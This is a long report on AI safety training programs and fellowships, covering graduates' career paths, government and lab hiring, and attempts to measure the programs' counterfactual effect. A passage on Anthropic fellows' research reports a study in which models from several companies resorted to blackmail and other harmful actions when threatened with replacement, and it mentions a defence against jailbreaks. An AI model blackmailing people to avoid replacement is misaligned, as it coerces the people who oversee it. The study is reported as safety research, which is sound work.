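UK AISI's mid-2026 advertisement for its model transparency team, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists training "through the MATS program or similar" as a useful sign in a research scientist, but not a requirement. The expected salary was £85,000 to £95,000, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. Roughly half of that is a special allowance on top of the civil service salary, so the government is already paying well above its normal rates to attract researchers.

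Foreign graduates have a better chance in technical jobs than in policy ones. UK AISI's *Careers* says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but policy and operations staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Security vetting can still be an obstacle, because the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but UK AISI's *Research Scientist*, an advertisement for work on chemical and biological risks, required the highest level and restricted nationality, so a fellow who had spent only three months in London would not qualify.

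The American equivalent is harder to enter. ERA lists one alumnus, Gabriel Mukobi, at the US AI Safety Institute, but the entry may be out of date because the government dropped that name in 2025. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). No program reports how many of its graduates have gone there.

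In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers, AI researchers and biologists to express interest in federal jobs, guest research posts and nonprofit collaborations. By the end of September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, though one still took part in a National Academies research associateship program. Employment at the centre requires US citizenship.

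The centre had also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Other staff also left, and the centre stopped publishing its research. By November, officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared this would lead to political interference, while others hoped it would bring more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

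Clearance also slows hiring elsewhere in Washington. CISA, which has hosted Horizon fellows, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency had cut its workforce the year before. Someone leaving a three-month fellowship may not be able to wait for clearance without other income, but a think tank can usually hire them immediately.

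Political suspicion affects the placement programs as well. The Washington Examiner's article raised concerns about Horizon's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A congressional office might refuse a fellow because of such concerns, even if the fellow costs it nothing. Horizon places fellows in both parties' offices, which gives it some protection. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* says the program is committed to bipartisanship and brings together people from different political backgrounds.

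### New routes for technical people

Several programs now try to move experienced people into policy. The Longitude DC Intensive, which Larkin lists among the newest policy programs, planned to bring 15 technical AI safety professionals to Washington for eight days in 2026 to learn how US AI policy works, meet people in the field and plan their next steps. The visit could help participants decide whether the work appeals to them, but they would still have to find jobs afterwards.

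Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship places professionals who already have government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. A machine-learning researcher without that experience would need Horizon's main fellowship, which does not require it. Horizon also added its senior level for the 2027 cohort, and Talos planned a program for people with at least ten years' experience.

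Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator could reach more people. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, who together received about $400,000 in career grants. In January 2026 Horizon planned to expand it to 100 to 150 participants a year. The program offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000, but it doesn't guarantee a placement, so applicants can't use Horizon's placement rate to estimate their chances here.

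Pay may also draw technical people to other work. A mid-level Horizon fellow receives $147,000 a year including the benefits payment. The MATS Residency, which has an option in Washington, starts at $155,000.

### Why do so few go into government?

By Kidd's figures, 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an institute like UK AISI, so lack of interest is probably not the main reason. Some may still have preferred a frontier lab.

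The programs' technical emphasis partly explains why few graduates entered government. Most MATS applicants choose the empirical track, and most government policy jobs make little use of the ability to train language models. But this cannot explain IAPS's results, since IAPS trains people for policy and most of its fellows still went to nonprofits.

A shortage of suitable openings is the most convincing explanation, at least for technical graduates. If each CAISSI employee costs $200,000, its whole budget would pay for 50 people. UK AISI has about 100 technical staff, which brings the total to about 150 jobs. If a fifth of those jobs became vacant each year and program graduates filled every one, the two institutes would hire 30 graduates a year, while MATS, ARENA and Pivotal trained about 380 to 420 people in 2026. The actual number would be lower, because the institutes also hire many people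 from industry, universities and the intelligence agencies. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, and most of those fellows could not work at CAISSI even if it were hiring.

Choice probably matters more for policy graduates. Brussels and Washington have many think tanks, which don't require clearance and can offer work on AI policy immediately. The programs also steer people towards them, since Talos has had trouble paying for government placements and Horizon sends all its junior fellows to think tanks. A survey asking graduates whether they had applied for government jobs, and what happened, would show how much of the difference is due to choice.

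### Moving to universities and out of them

Some graduates of the technical programs go on to academic careers. Pivotal Research says alumni have started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, the Swiss university EPFL and the Max Planck institutes in Germany. It does not say how many of its 129 alumni have done so, and the number could be as low as four. In MATS's small follow-up from December 2024, four of 18 were doing PhDs. ERA lists one of its 27 selected alumni at Harvard and another at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

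Policy fellows are often at universities already. One of IAPS's 12 fellows was continuing a PhD at Princeton, and two others were finishing master's degrees. Another was going to work at New York University on AI governance and the moral status of digital minds, alongside roles at think tanks. None of the 12 was reported to be starting a doctorate, and no program provides usable figures on how many graduates become postdocs or lecturers.

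A program can also change what someone studies without changing where they work. One ERA fellow from 2024 said the fellowship had let them focus their existing PhD more on AI safety. If they finish the doctorate and stay in the field, the program may have added a researcher whom a count of job changes would not include.

Movement out of universities is easier to see at the start of a program. In ARENA's summer 2026 run, 12 of the 26 participants held a doctorate or were working towards one. ARENA doesn't say how many planned to leave academia. Those who take university jobs could eventually teach AI safety there, which would reduce the need for separate programs. If most leave for nonprofits and companies, universities will have fewer people able to teach it.

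A doctorate also helps people move from a university into government. Horizon counts one as at least three years of relevant full-time work, so someone who has just finished a PhD can apply for a place in Congress or a federal agency that pays $130,000 a year. A recent graduate without a doctorate can apply only for a think-tank place, which pays $78,000.

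## What do fellowships run by AI companies lead to?

Anthropic hires far more program graduates than any government or university is known to hire. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and over a third of fellows in past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Little is known about where the others went. OpenAI's first safety fellows don't finish until February 2027, and Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run a comparable fellowship.

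### How the Anthropic program grew

Anthropic announced its fellowship in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows would spend six months on safety research with mentors from the company, and Anthropic wanted each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It was looking mainly for mid-career technical people who didn't know how to move into the field. The pilot expanded Anthropic's existing work with outside collaborators, with whom its researchers had completed about a dozen projects in the previous year.

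Fellows were not Anthropic employees. They received $2,100 a week, and the company set aside about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing and other research costs, according to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*. Later in 2025, when Anthropic advertised for someone to lead the program, each fellowship lasted about two months, with a four-month extension for fellows who did well. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered four months at $3,850 a week.

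| | Pilot (from March 2025) | Second cohort (autumn 2025) | 2026 cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10–15 planned | 32 | more than 150 in total |
| Length | 6 months | about 2 months, plus up to 4 | 4 months, with possible extension |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | – | $3,850 |
| Monthly research budget | about $10,000 | about $15,000 | about $15,000 |

The 2026 total is an estimate. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and the first two cohorts included at most 47 of them if the pilot kept to its planned size. If the May and July cohorts were the only others that had started, they averaged more than 75 people each, though another cohort would lower that average.

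An Anthropic fellow now receives about $16,700 a month, more than three times the MATS stipend for summer 2026, although MATS also covers housing and meals. Unlike MATS, Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

Fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, which give any paying customer access to a company's AI models. This makes their work easier to publish and lets other researchers repeat much of it. But fellows without internal access cannot examine unreleased models or check how Anthropic trains its models.

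Constellation manages applications and interviews, and runs the shared workspace in Berkeley where many of the fellows work. Other fellows use a workspace in London or work remotely. Constellation also runs its own fellowship, Astra.

### Where the 1.6% acceptance rate comes from

Larkin puts the Anthropic program's acceptance rate at about 1.6% and credits *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026). The roadmap calculated the rate from 32 participants and more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, citing a social media post. The same numbers appear in Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), a news item about Bilgehan Sel, a fellow in the second cohort. Anthropic presumably gave the numbers to its fellows.

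The 1.6% rate therefore describes one cohort, and it may be slightly too low for that cohort because the roadmap's count covers only people who took part, and others may have turned down offers. The rate is also probably out of date. A cohort of 75 would need about 4,700 applications to produce the same rate, more than twice as many as in autumn 2025. Applications may have grown that much, since the pay is high and Anthropic has become much better known, but no figures for 2026 are available.

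### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has reported results several times, using a different measure almost every time.

| Published | Fellows covered | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26, program page | first cohort | over 80% produced papers | over 40% joined full-time |
| Winter 2025–26, job posting | previous cohorts | over 80% produced papers | over 40% received a full-time offer |
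| May 2026, job posting | previous cohorts | – | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026, program page | past cohorts for jobs | over 65% published work | over 35% joined to work on AI safety |

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's program page, over 40% of the first cohort joined the company and over 80% produced papers. If that cohort had 10 to 15 people, five to seven were hired and nine to 13 produced papers. A single hire would have changed the hiring rate by seven to ten percentage points, so the rate was a poor guide to what later fellows could expect.

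The range Anthropic gave in May 2026 suggests that the share of fellows who received offers varied a lot between cohorts. In a cohort of 32, it would mean eight to 16 offers.

The autumn 2026 figure covers many more people. If it applied to all 200 fellows, Anthropic had hired at least 70. But the fellows who started in July had not finished when Anthropic was advertising for its January cohort. If there were 75 of them and the figure left them out, the number hired would be about 44. Either way, Anthropic went from hiring a handful of fellows to hiring dozens, while the share it hired fell only slightly. Both numbers are higher than the guess of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in the September 2025 count of the field. Its safety teams must have grown considerably since then, unless that guess was too low.

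The share of fellows who publish seems to have fallen further. Anthropic's winter posting gave the 80% figure for its "previous cohorts", but the University of Chicago's later *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives it for only one of the earlier cohorts. The newest figure is 65%. Papers often appear months after the work is finished, so recent fellows have had less time to publish, and their research was not necessarily worse. Anthropic may also have taken more people whose projects didn't work out, which would be normal for a program that expands quickly.

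For fellows it did not hire, Anthropic reports only that it helped "many more" to work full-time on safety at other organisations. This leaves roughly 80 to 130 people without a known destination, depending on how many had finished. Some were probably still students. Sel was partway through a PhD and may have gone back to it. Others may work at Anthropic in other roles, because the 35% covers only those who joined to work on safety. An outsider could trace many of these fellows, since most have published under their own names.

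### From safety research to AI research

In December 2024, Anthropic wrote that its fellowship program would "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and it was still using almost the same words in March 2026. In a posting dated 12 April, it said the program's purpose was to "foster AI research and engineering talent", without the word "safety".

The subjects had changed too. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) listed five tracks in June: AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems, and economics and policy. All five were still open for the January 2027 cohort, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (USC Viterbi, 2026).

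Researchers also use reinforcement learning to make models safer, so it is not always capabilities work. But Anthropic's own May posting distinguished fellows working on safety and security, whom Constellation supports, from those on "capabilities-focused projects", whom Anthropic supports directly. Everyone applied through the same portal, though Anthropic was trying to change that.

At least some Anthropic fellows now work on making AI systems more capable. Anthropic has not necessarily cut back on safety research, because the program grew severalfold and the number of safety fellows could have risen even if their share fell. The program page for safety fellows still describes only safety research, in areas such as interpretability, AI security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally). The April wording could be a general description meant to cover all five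 tracks. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows each track takes, so it is unclear whether fewer now work on safety.

The change makes it harder to count people in AI safety. The total of more than 200 may include fellows on the newer tracks. Someone who traces careers on LinkedIn, as Clay did, could easily count every Anthropic fellow as a safety researcher, though that would have been fair in 2025.

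Anthropic also uses the word "fellow" for jobs that don't train people for AI safety careers. For the role of *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, it sought experts in philosophy, law, economics and similar subjects to spend four months inside the company testing and improving its model Claude in their fields. These fellows receive $100,000 to $167,000 and use internal tools, and AI safety is one of the subjects they might work on. A similar Anthropic program brings in scientists and engineers.

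### OpenAI, the Anthropic Residency and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot for external researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, which hosts both companies' fellows and provides the email address for applicants' questions.

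OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's rule is looser, since its fellows "primarily" use outside infrastructure. OpenAI's announcement does not mention jobs at the company, whereas the residency it started in 2022 was offered as a pathway to a full-time role and paid residents as employees.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of very advanced AI. The investigation did not cause the fellowship, since OpenAI can't have designed a five-month program and arranged office space in a few hours, but it may have affected when OpenAI announced it.

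The Anthropic Residency is for professors, company founders and senior engineers from other technical fields. Anthropic pays residents at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, roughly two to two and a half times what a fellow receives, so a six-week placement would pay about $40,000 to $58,000. Residents work with frontier models on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, and get time to study machine learning, which they don't need to know beforehand. Anthropic prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices and says most of its full-time research jobs require moving there. Applications closed on 22 November, so there are no results yet.

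The roadmap lists only two safety fellowships run by frontier labs, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is a funding call. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company and several partners for researchers worldwide who study the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The money would pay for about 80 fellowships on Anthropic's terms, but it funds research projects rather than a cohort of trainees. Google DeepMind's researchers do mentor newcomers in independent programs such as MATS.

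### Recruitment or outside research?

Anthropic openly uses its fellowship to recruit. Its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts listed interest in a full-time job at the company as one sign that an applicant would be a good fit. In 2025, Anthropic told applicants that working with outsiders had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". Four months of joint research is a much better test of a researcher than an interview, and Anthropic can run it without employing anyone.

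The strongest evidence comes from the advertisement for a program leader, which listed recruiting and the "talent pipeline" among the leader's main duties. According to the advertisement, most recent hires on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had come from the fellowship and similar programs.

But according to the same sentence in the advertisement, these collaborations produced most of the team's research papers, which fits the view that the fellowship is a way of getting research done. The cost also supports this view. A fellow costs up to about $125,000, with $65,000 for the stipend and $60,000 for research. If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic spends about $360,000 per hire, not including mentors' time. That is a lot to spend on recruitment alone, and it makes more sense if Anthropic also values the research, including the work of the fellows it doesn't hire.

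Some of that research is useful outside Anthropic. Fellows released a method for tracing some of the steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and anyone can use it on the models it supports. In another project, fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from different companies took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they were threatened with replacement or given conflicting goals. Anthropic lists this study among the fellowship's achievements, even though the results reflect poorly on the industry.

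Other projects have helped Anthropic more directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a few examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models. The company would probably have needed to pay for work like this anyway.

The term "outside research" also overstates the fellows' independence. The fellows are outsiders, but Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, which have to fit the company's research priorities. A fellow who wanted to study whether Anthropic's safety policies were adequate would need a mentor there willing to supervise the project. OpenAI calls the work it funds independent, but it also sets priority areas and supplies the mentors.

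There is therefore good evidence that fellowships lead to recruitment, at least at Anthropic, and that fellows do useful research. It is much less clear whether the research would have happened anyway. Anthropic had about a dozen outside collaborations a year before the program existed, and it now has more than ten times as many fellows, so most of these projects probably depended on the funding. But without it, the fellows might have done other safety research. The roadmap estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the typical person accepted to a full-time safety fellowship has already published as first author at a top machine-learning conference. Someone with that record could often have found a place at MATS, in a doctoral program or in a job.

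## Did the programs cause these careers?

The programs probably caused some of these careers, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. For BlueDot's introductory course and AI Safety Camp, which are easier to get into than the main fellowships, rough estimates suggest that 6% to 8% of participants entered the field because of the program. No comparable estimate exists for MATS or any other highly selective fellowship.

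### Why a placement rate is not an effect

Selective programs admit people who were already likely to succeed, so some graduates would have found AI safety jobs anyway. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its graduates did and what they would have done without it.

In a hypothetical program, 80 of every 100 fellows enter AI safety, as do 50 of every 100 equally strong applicants whom the program rejected. The program's effect is 30 percentage points, and 50 of those 80 fellows would have entered the field without it. If 75 of the rejected applicants had entered, the placement rate would still be 80%, but the effect would be only five points.

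Researchers have found this problem in elite education. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compared American students who had applied to similar colleges. For men, the apparent advantage of attending a more selective college disappeared.

Even if a program gets its fellows jobs they would not otherwise have had, it may not enlarge the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If employers could have filled 20 of the 30 extra jobs in the example just as well, the field gained only 10 people. None of the 17 programs in that audit had published anything on whom employers would have hired instead.

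### Participants before and after

In 2022, BlueDot Impact's alignment course received 450 applications and offered 342 places. Only 18 of the 342 (5%) were working on AI safety when accepted. By 2024, BlueDot found that 123 were working on it roughly full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. BlueDot sent a survey and also looked up everyone on a full list of names online, so it avoided the worst problems of opt-in surveys.

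But the increase of 105 people does not measure the course's effect. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The field was also growing quickly, so people with such plans had more jobs to apply for. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused, as Thomas-Walters notes.

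The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot compared their original plans with their survey answers and what they later did, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. That group is at most 6% of the 342. Some of the other 85 may have needed the course too, since many people never carry out a tentative plan. But BlueDot did not know who attended each session in 2022, so some of the people counted as successes may barely have taken part.

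BlueDot could easily improve the estimate by looking up the 108 applicants who did not get a place. They were probably weaker candidates on average, but if 25% of them now worked in AI safety, it would be hard to credit the course with most of the 105.

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* reached a similar figure by another method. It examined 101 participants in three online camps and found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had done so since, not counting work from the camp itself. It then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If none of the people who didn't respond had changed career, the share would be four of 249, or 1.6%.

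The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, a conflict of interest that Arb disclosed. Even so, it is the only outside assessment that any of the 17 audited programs has commissioned and published in full. It has no comparison group either, so some of the eight might have started publishing without the camp.

### What alumni say helped them

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them.

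| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the summary beside the table, alumni mainly named connections and a stronger CV, and named skills less often. In the table, however, skills come first. The summary would be defensible if it combined CVs, connections and references, which together received 75 mentions. But alumni could name more than one benefit, so those mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people.

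The ranking matters because someone who has learned to do research can do work that might not otherwise get done, while a stronger CV may only help one applicant beat another for the same job. A fellowship on a CV still has some value to employers, because the fellowship's selection process saves them time. When a reader made this point, Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent finding the same person.

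In its earlier survey, MATS asked more directly what would have happened without the program. It reported in 2024 that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could describe almost any event. The more specific answers were less impressive, with 10% saying MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% saying by one to six months.

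A few alumni thought MATS had done some harm. One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, and another felt out of place in the AI safety community afterward. These answers suggest that respondents were willing to be critical, but even honest respondents cannot observe how their careers would have gone without MATS.

### How much time ARENA saves

ARENA's summer 2026 participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. That total is the sum of ARENA's figures for four weeks of teaching: 2.6 weeks for neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for model evaluations. Participants spent the fifth week of the course on projects and careers, so by their own estimates they saved 5.6 weeks. Comparing the total with all five weeks gives 4.6, which slightly understates the saving.

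These estimates assume that participants would have studied the material without the course. One participant doubted they would have learned even 10% of it alone, and the course did far more for someone like that than save a few weeks. Six of the 26 already had job offers, and the course may have made them better at those jobs without affecting whether they got them.

The estimate for interpretability has also fallen, from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 3.2 in the next run and 2.4 in summer 2026. The latest participants were more academically senior, and better AI tools may have made studying alone easier. If AI tools are the reason, ARENA will save people less time in future unless its curriculum keeps changing.

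### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

A better test would compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) used it on admissions to all 35 public universities in Texas, where test-score cut-offs decided many applications. Students barely admitted were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those barely rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

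For an AI safety program, the study would need every applicant's score or rank, the admission decision, and what each person was doing later. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find most of these outcomes online. The programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. They should also publish the method before looking at the results, so that they cannot quietly drop unfavourable results.

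MATS has most of what it needs to estimate its effect on careers. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. It could compare those 63 with the 63 lowest-ranked applicants who received offers. If 80% of the admitted group and 50% of the waiting list entered the field, the difference would be 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is small enough to show a real effect. If the rates were 80% and 70%, the difference would be 10 points and the margin about 15, so the result could easily be chance. MATS would need several cohorts to detect a small effect, and a program the size of LASR Labs would have to pool its data with other programs.

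MATS also lacks a single admission cut-off, because each stream ranks its own applicants. Researchers would have to compare applicants within each stream and exclude anyone later admitted from the waiting list. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines applicants near an earlier cut-off, but it measures mentors' choices rather than careers. Streams ranked about 11% of the applicants MATS had advanced on a language model's recommendation despite low scores, compared with about 19% of those who advanced normally.

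Rejected applicants usually apply elsewhere, which makes it harder to interpret any comparison between them and the people accepted. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* was written by someone whom several fellowships rejected before MATS accepted them. Suppose that a fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field from 40% to 80%, and that a quarter of rejected applicants get into an equally good program. The rejected group's rate will then be 50%, and the comparison will show an effect of 30 points, although the true benefit of a fellowship is 40. A funder could still use the 30-point figure to judge how much this program adds when others exist, but it would understate the loss if all the programs closed.

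None of the 17 audited programs has published such a comparison or any follow-up of rejected applicants. ML4Good, which was not in the audit, said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

In response to the audit, Kidd said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also objected to another reader's proposal to choose fellows at random, because mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants. Neither point counts against studying past applicants, because such a study would not change who gets in and could measure speed by recording how long each person took to find a job.

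A better objection is that a few exceptional people may produce most of a program's benefit. Someone who works with ML4Good wrote that its bootcamps run mostly for the best three of 15 participants, and a study of borderline applicants would provide little information about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is often true of getting a job, but less obviously so of starting an organisation.

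### Founders, references and replaceable workers

Founders' testimony is the best evidence that MATS had a large effect. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus thought their research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. The founders of Cadenza Labs thought their organisation probably would not have existed without the program. Founders know where their ideas, colleagues and first funding came from, though they may give too much credit to a program that helped them. The objection that someone else would have filled the post is also weaker for founders, because a new organisation creates jobs.

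Programs could plausibly have these effects by introducing participants to collaborators and to people who can provide references. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. In MATS's own admissions, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the type of reference most strongly linked to selection. If other employers weigh references similarly, a capable outsider could have trouble getting hired without a program that introduces them to such people.

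MATS may not deserve all the credit for Apollo. According to Arb Research, AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among the camp's results.

The most serious doubt is that graduates would have entered the field anyway and took jobs that others could have done. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way in. But people who want to work in AI safety aren't always able to, and the other 70% presumably needed at least some money. The objection that others could have done the jobs is harder to dismiss. Far more people finish research programs each year than the field adds jobs, so an employer who loses one good junior candidate can probably find another. The programs may therefore add more by producing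 founders, managers or mentors than by producing more junior researchers.

Kairos can answer the first half of this doubt better than most. Many of the roughly 80 people it found in full-time jobs had not attended any other organisation's AI safety programs, and it mainly recruits people at an early stage. Its conclusion that it was mostly responsible for a large share of these careers is plausible, but Kairos has not published the surveys behind it.

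### What a career change costs

| Program | Cost per participant | Cost per person who changed career |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | £440 | about £7,500, if the course changed 20 careers |
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | about £7,500 | no estimate |
| MATS, at winter 2027 rates | about $52,000 in stipends | no estimate |

BlueDot's cost per career change would fall to about £1,400 if the course caused all 105 people's career changes. Arb's middle estimates for AI Safety Camp are $12,000 to $30,000. The ARENA figure is an Open Philanthropy grant of £245,895 divided by 33 participants.

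The MATS figure assumes that three-quarters of fellows take a six-month extension, and it leaves out housing, staff and computing. If the program's effect were 30 percentage points, as in the invented example, MATS would pay about $173,000 in stipends for each additional person in the field, or about $520,000 if the effect were 10 points. But fellows produce research while they receive stipends, so only part of the money is a training cost. MATS also takes people much closer to a research job than BlueDot does, and the same person may need both programs.

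Estimates of the research these people go on to do are even less certain. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compared programs by the quality-adjusted years of research they were expected to add per $1 million. One of Arb's researchers tried a similar calculation for AI Safety Camp and got 333 years. Changing two assumptions, by discounting later years by 20% annually and counting only half the recruits as scientists, cut the result to about 75.

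In 2020 and 2023, the funder Coefficient Giving asked a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers, according to its *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Asking about every influence at once is fairer than having each program survey its own alumni. But a survey of people mostly already in the field can't show how many others took the same courses and went elsewhere.

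More recently, Coefficient Giving judged career-advising programs, most of them outside AI safety, by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for their budget. According to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and the funder was considering a project to set common standards. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it has never published the results.

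## Has AI safety become a profession with a stable way in?

AI safety has only partly become a profession. Many people now work in it full-time, and newcomers can follow a roughly agreed order of training programs. But there is no licence or common standard of competence, and employers rely heavily on the judgement of people they already trust. The way into training is fairly stable, but the step from training to a job is much less so.

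### What makes an occupation a profession?

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the sociologist Wilensky (1964) examined the history of 18 occupations and found that the established professions had usually developed in a similar order. People start doing the work full-time, then set up training schools and associations. Later they win legal protection, such as licensing, and adopt a formal code of ethics.

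| Stage | AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes, about 1,100 people by September 2025 |
| Training schools | Yes, but mostly short programs outside universities |
| Associations | Some exist, but none controls entry |
| Licensing | None |
| Code of ethics | None shared across the field |

AI safety most clearly resembles a profession in offering full-time work. Labs, nonprofits, governments and the MATS Residency all pay salaries for it. Professional associations matter much less. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for example, holds conferences, but researchers don't have to join it to get a job.

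AI safety research requires no licence, so anyone can call themselves an AI safety researcher, and no professional body can bar someone for bad work. Machine-learning research in general has no licence either, so the lack of one is not a sign that AI safety work is careless. General codes of ethics for computing exist, but they don't settle questions specific to this field, such as whether to publish a safety method that would also make models more capable.

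Wilensky expected very few occupations to gain the authority of medicine or law, and warned that calling every change "professionalization" would hide newer ways of organising work. AI safety may therefore never complete his sequence of steps toward becoming a profession.

An occupation's authority also depends on what its members know. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that the best basis is knowledge that is neither so vague that laypeople share it nor so specific that it is "easily programmed". Some of it has to be learned through supervised practice. AI safety only partly fits this description, because AI models can already do much of the engineering that a bootcamp teaches. Research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, is harder to write down, and researchers learn it largely by working with someone who has it.

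### Is there a recognised order of programs?

The May 2026 roadmap that gave Anthropic's 1.6% acceptance rate, by an author named Mikhail, sorts technical programs into four levels:

1. two BlueDot courses, lasting five and six days
2. ARENA, in person or through its online material
3. part-time, unpaid online fellowships such as SPAR
4. full-time, paid, on-site fellowships such as MATS

Mikhail expects most people to need several part-time fellowships before they produce a strong result, ideally a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Someone who does well at the fourth level should be ready for a research job. People who already have engineering skills and several publications can skip the early levels.

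A person who took every step, including two three-month part-time fellowships, would spend more than 10 months in programs. If the last program was MATS and they took the extension, the total would be 16 to 22 months. They would also have to wait between programs, because most run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly, as Larkin notes.

The order is recent and informal. A former MATS employee commented that even they had not had such a clear view of how to sequence the fellowships. Another 2026 guide, *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*, orders them differently, placing LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal in a middle stage with SPAR and ARENA, below MATS and the Anthropic fellowship. By Mikhail's criteria, LASR Labs belongs at the same level as MATS because it is also full-time, paid and on-site. The second guide acknowledges that its placements are partly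 a matter of impression. Both guides put SPAR before MATS but differ on what comes between them.

The programs are more alike in what they expect people to know. According to Mikhail, many fellowship mentors assume applicants know ARENA's material, even when they don't say so. ARENA's public curriculum is therefore close to a shared syllabus for technical newcomers. But there is no shared exam, so someone who studied it alone needs another way to prove they learned it.

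### What did employers want in 2024?

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and other experts about the people the field needed. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types:

- A connector links theory to experiments and opens new lines of research. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples.
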